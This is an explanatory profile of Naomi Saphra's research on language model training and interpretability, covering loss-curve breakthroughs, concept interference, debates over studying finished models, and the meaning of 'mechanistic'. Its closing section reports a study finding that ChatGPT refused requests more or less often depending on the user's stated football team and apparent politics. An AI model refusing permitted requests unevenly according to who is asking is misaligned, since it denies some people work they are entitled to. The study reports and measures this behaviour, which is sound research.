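*Sudden Drops in the Loss* had examined a breakthrough visible in BERT's loss curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that many more are hidden because the curve is an average across examples. If the loss drops suddenly for one group of examples at step 1,000, for another at step 1,100 and so on, the average falls gradually. A single example may also depend on several skills that the model learns at different times.

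They therefore split the loss both by example and by the direction in which training moves the model across the loss landscape. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), works out how much of each example's improvement came from movement in each of a small set of directions:

1. Go through the saved checkpoints and, at each one, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. (These are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) Keep only what earlier directions have not already covered.
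2. For each example x and direction b, estimate how much the movement between two checkpoints changed the loss. The main term is ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩, which is the slope of the example's loss along b multiplied by the distance the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the distance is 0.1, the loss fell by about 0.2. A second term corrects for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives every example a separate loss curve for each direction.
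4. Discard directions along which the average loss rose, since these mostly reflect the weights swinging back and forth. Within each remaining direction, also discard examples whose loss rose.
5. Group the remaining curves by shape, one direction at a time, and look at what the examples in each group have in common.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer Transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping individual digits by their ordinary loss curves sorted them by position, because the model learned different positions, such as the hundreds and the units, at different times. It did not separate out the digits that required carrying a 1 from the previous column. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. POLCA produced a group in which 97% did.

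That comparison favors POLCA somewhat, because grouping the curves separately for each direction gives it more chances to find a good group. But Kangaslahti and colleagues found a group with 90% carries along the second direction they examined, so the result doesn't depend on a long search. An older method that splits the loss by individual weight reached 79%. About 36% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. Grouping the ordinary curves revealed no breakthroughs that late.

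They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", from similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. When the model got better at one kind of phrase, it tended to get worse at the other by a smaller amount.

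The English results are harder to judge, since nobody knows in advance which skills the model should learn, and the researchers refined the labels by hand. Examples that improve together may not rely on the same mechanism. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* tested its explanation by suppressing the structure it thought responsible, and the skills POLCA finds still need a similar test. The method also requires frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, so applying it to a large model would require directions that take less computation to find.

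### Adversarial Concept Search

Near the end of the fellowship, Saphra turned from how models learn to where finished models fail. Developers often test a language model on problems that people find hard, but the model may fail on different ones. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations of ideas will make a model fail, before they write any questions that combine them.

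Their method assumes that a model represents a concept as one or more directions in the space of its internal numbers. The model has more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must lie close together, which is known as superposition. In theory, a model can still tell the concepts apart perfectly if only a few are active at once. Lu and colleagues propose that real models do this imperfectly, and that concepts with similar directions interfere when a question needs both.

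Consider the question of when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues give the model its two parts separately, "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell", and record the internal numbers at the last word of each. They subtract the average for similar prompts, because otherwise the general type of question dominates the comparison. They then calculate the compositional interference

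CI = max_i (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

where a_1 to a_n are the directions involved. With only two directions, CI is zero if they are at right angles and 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart. The higher it is, the likelier the model should be to fail on the full question.

Lu and colleagues began with toy models that turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. CI ranked commands by difficulty better than chance in every model whose accuracy was not close to zero or 100%. They then tested three language models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on two-part questions, using only those whose parts the model could answer separately. All three models did worse as interference rose. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between CI and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions, though averaging within groups makes the correlation look stronger than it is for individual questions.

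The same approach worked for facts in other languages. Lu and colleagues compared the model's representation of a fact in English with a set of directions typical of text in another language, such as Spanish. The comparison predicted which facts the model would get wrong in that language, without anyone translating the question. The one exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model learned enough Chinese to store facts in it directly, in which case it would have nothing to combine.

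A developer could use these predictions to decide which data to collect or translate first. The method still involves some testing on combined questions, since Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the examples to choose which layer of the model to measure. The correlation also does not prove that interference causes the errors. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps and might accumulate interference.

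### Boston University

Saphra became an assistant professor in Boston University's Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences on 1 July 2026. Her stated goal, in her university profile, is "to completely and comprehensively understand language model training". She has also begun working with natural and social scientists to learn about the world by studying how models simulate it. Her homepage lists fish, stars and weather among the subjects.

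In April 2026, Saphra's homepage invited applications from PhD students to start at Boston University that year. She told applicants that she is mainly interested in understanding systems, and that those who want to build or fix models should consider another adviser. She wrote that when she and her collaborators do find a way to improve a model, it is "entirely by accident".

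## Public arguments about how to study AI

Saphra has also argued publicly that other researchers should pay more attention to training. She made the case in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient that expands a post from her blog. She uses the title phrase to mean explaining a finished model without considering how it developed.

The essay starts with a belief Europeans held for centuries, that a cuckoo's egg honored the nesting bird by giving it a chance to show hospitality. The bird feeds the cuckoo chick devotedly, so anyone who only watched the nest could go on believing this. An observer would need to know something about how cuckoos evolved to see that the bird is being duped.

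Saphra thinks a structure inside a trained model can mislead in the same way as an evolved trait, though she doesn't claim that stochastic gradient descent is literally evolution. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function, or it may be a side effect that never had a function, like junk DNA. Structures can also depend on one another or compete. An animal has to sense light before it can evolve a complex eye, and one with a strong sense of smell may lose some sharpness of vision. She argues that language models are likely to contain leftover structures because they behave so differently early in training, when their predictions resemble those based on simple counts of short word sequences.

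In one of her examples, trained models tend to have similar representations for words with a close grammatical link, which could mean that the models organize sentences hierarchically. But "football" and "match" also occur together often, so a model may only have learned which words appear together. Saphra finds the hierarchical explanation more convincing because models learn local patterns first in training, then learn longer ones more easily by building on familiar phrases. This is weaker support than the essay suggests, since the rule that her own LSTMs learned from familiar phrases didn't carry over to new material.

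She also describes nearly making the same mistake herself. When she and her NYU colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT models formed groups, they suspected that each group was stuck in its own basin. But one group might simply have been at an earlier stage because its runs were slower. Comparing several checkpoints showed that some models were trapped, while others were still moving toward the better group. The blog version of *Interpretability Creationism* mentions only the trapped ones.

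She advises researchers to repeat any analysis of a finished model on several training checkpoints. She also accepts that causal claims about models need interventions as well as observation, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics.

### What editing a finished model can show

Researchers already test causes by editing finished models, but Saphra argues that the results can be misleading. In 2025, Quanta Magazine raised the objection that if switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron seems to matter for French, whatever its history. Saphra replied that the neuron might just interact strongly with the rest of the model, so interfering with it would do damage, but not necessarily for the reason the researcher had in mind. Her essay adds that an edit can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, and its erratic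 behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

Saphra gave Quanta an example from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly only to one class of image, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing these neurons during training, even though the neurons appear necessary for recognizing cats. Researchers could not have discovered this by switching the neurons off in a trained network, because the rest of the network would already have adapted to having them.

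Her reply has limits. If editing a neuron reliably ruins a model's French, the finished model depends on that neuron somehow, and someone who only wants to change this model's behavior may not need to know more. The edit can't show why the neuron is there, or whether a model could be good at French without it. Timing alone doesn't settle the matter either. The best evidence comes from intervening during training, as in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, so Saphra objects more to when researchers intervene than to intervention itself.

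That kind of experiment is rarely possible on the models most people use. Saphra told Quanta that companies seldom give access to checkpoints from partway through training, and that researchers hardly ever see more than one training run of a large model.

### The case for reading finished networks

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made an optimistic case for studying a network's neurons directly. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI company, and earlier helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. Many neurons had seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. If that were so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could interpret the network, usually by training a second model to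 do it.

Cammarata now thinks the field misread its main evidence. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but still didn't mix unrelated things. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main function and another 7% had two related ones.

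Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported doubts from several researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but didn't change the overall picture much.

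Even if the percentages hold up, they don't answer Saphra's objection. The cat neurons were easy to interpret too, and the networks did better without them. Cammarata also relies on training history for an important example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This mixture looks arbitrary in the finished model but makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron develop during training. Cammarata says that watching other neurons develop has confirmed the pattern.

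### Predicting what a model will do

Saphra has also worked on a different standard for interpretations, which is whether they predict behavior in situations the researcher hasn't examined. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as valid or invalid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

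- **Counting:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The string "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second, because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The researchers kept strings like this out of training, then tested the models on 1,000 of them to find out which rule each had learned. The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training.

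Most models followed one rule or the other, but on the new strings a few accepted anything that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones and every model was at least 99% accurate. All of these models had one layer and no weight decay. Similar models that ended up counting often went through a phase of classifying new strings by their first symbol. Victoria Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule survives as a vestigial circuit, which the model learned to suppress only on familiar strings. This supports the comparison with evolution but also complicates it, because Saphra had described vestigial structures as unimportant to how the finished model works, and this one, if it exists, determines the model's answers whenever the data changes.

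To predict which rule a model would follow, they recorded which positions its attention heads attended to when it gave an answer on ordinary strings. Some heads separated positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Models with hierarchical heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Attention also predicted the rule in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

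The researchers then disabled the heads. Some hierarchical heads had been suppressing the nesting rule, and in the English models, disabling the heads did not change behavior on new sentences. So attention was a useful sign of the rule but not a straightforward cause of it. They compare this to genetics, where correlations can link red hair to painkiller tolerance, while editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes. They write that their aim is instrumentalist, meaning that a description of a model's internals is good enough if it predicts well, even if it isn't the true mechanism.

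This study succeeded by analyzing finished models, which is in tension with *Interpretability Creationism*. But it relied on comparing 270 models, and no one has that many versions of a leading chatbot. Parentheses are also much simpler than what people ask chatbots about.

### Does a description of a model come from that model?

Some researchers have tried to avoid interpreting a language model's internal activity themselves by having another model describe it in words. They feed numbers from inside the first model, the target, into the second, the verbalizer, and ask it questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, including Saphra, asked whether the verbalizer's answers contain anything that the target's input text wouldn't already provide.

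They tested two methods on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes passes the verbalizer the numbers for a single word and needs no extra training when both models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) passes the numbers for the whole input and trains the verbalizer to read them. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model only the text and the question. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six types of fact.

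| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Ministral, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average. LIT did better on some types of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% with Llama), but it had extra training that the text-only model lacked.

Next, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's internal numbers. When they gave an ordinary Llama model only the reconstruction, it roughly matched LIT on most types of fact. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

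They then designed a test in which the verbalizer and the target had different knowledge. When the verbalizer had information that the target lacked, it often answered from that information as if describing the target. That's a serious problem for anyone using the method to find out what knowledge a model has. Using a verbalizer from another model family didn't work well either. When Ministral read Llama's numbers with LIT, it never got more than 20% right on any type of fact.

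### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra told Quanta that the most important question about any description of a model is whether researchers can say precisely what their words mean. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, applied that question to the name of their own field. They found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network's behavior through causal mechanisms inside it.
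- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

A standard example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head, which helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to what came after it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet this definition, because they don't explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern.

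Saphra's own work shows that the definitions can conflict. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* meets the narrow technical definition because it changed a structure inside BERT and measured the effect. But Saphra and Wiegreffe list it as work from the language-processing community, so it falls outside the narrow cultural definition.

They trace the confusion to a historical accident. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in work on image classifiers by OpenAI researchers. Most interpretability research on images at the time highlighted the pixels that influenced a network's answer. Olah wanted a name for studying the network's internal circuits instead, which was new in computer vision. When the same researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others had been analyzing networks' internals since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop,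 BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

The newcomers often came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning. Many were drawn by the argument that language models threaten human survival and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publishing because it might help others build more dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers didn't know that this community was growing, then complained that it was rediscovering their methods. The boundary between the two groups' work became hard to defend on technical grounds. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

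The older community then moved toward the label "mechanistic interpretability" because charities in the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars in grants for such research and students were excited about the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention free pizza, a reference to student societies that discuss AI risk over meals.

Nearly all the complaints they quote come from the language-processing side, which includes Saphra, though they thank both Olah and Nanda for discussion and feedback. They also credit the newcomers with making the field popular and urge the two communities to work together. They neither endorse nor dispute the arguments about existential risk.

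They did warn that people worried about AI risk might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability, and that the field might lose some funding as a result. A milder shift happened at Google DeepMind, where Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Saphra, Orgad, Barez and colleagues also take a practical view, arguing that the field should judge its findings by whether they help people make concrete decisions outside it. This is compatible with Saphra's practice of sending students who want to fix models to other advisers, because knowing where a model will fail can help someone decide whether to use it, even if the researcher never tries to repair it.

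### Refusals that depend on the user

Saphra argues for understanding language models partly on social grounds. "If we have these models everywhere, we should understand what they're doing", she told Quanta Magazine. One study she co-wrote concerns how a chatbot may refuse a request from one person and grant it to another, a difference that a single user would be unlikely to notice.

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans (2024)* reports how often ChatGPT refused requests from simulated users who first told it about themselves, in some cases by naming the American football team they supported. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often in every category. It refused them 5% more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans when they asked for censored information, 7% more often on right-leaning political requests and 10% more often on left-leaning ones.

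The Chargers result may not mean much by itself, since one of the league's 32 teams has to come last. The pattern across teams is more informative. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more ChatGPT's refusals to simulated fans of that team tended to resemble its refusals to users who said they were conservative, although the correlation was only moderate. For example, ChatGPT treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative in the league, much like those users.
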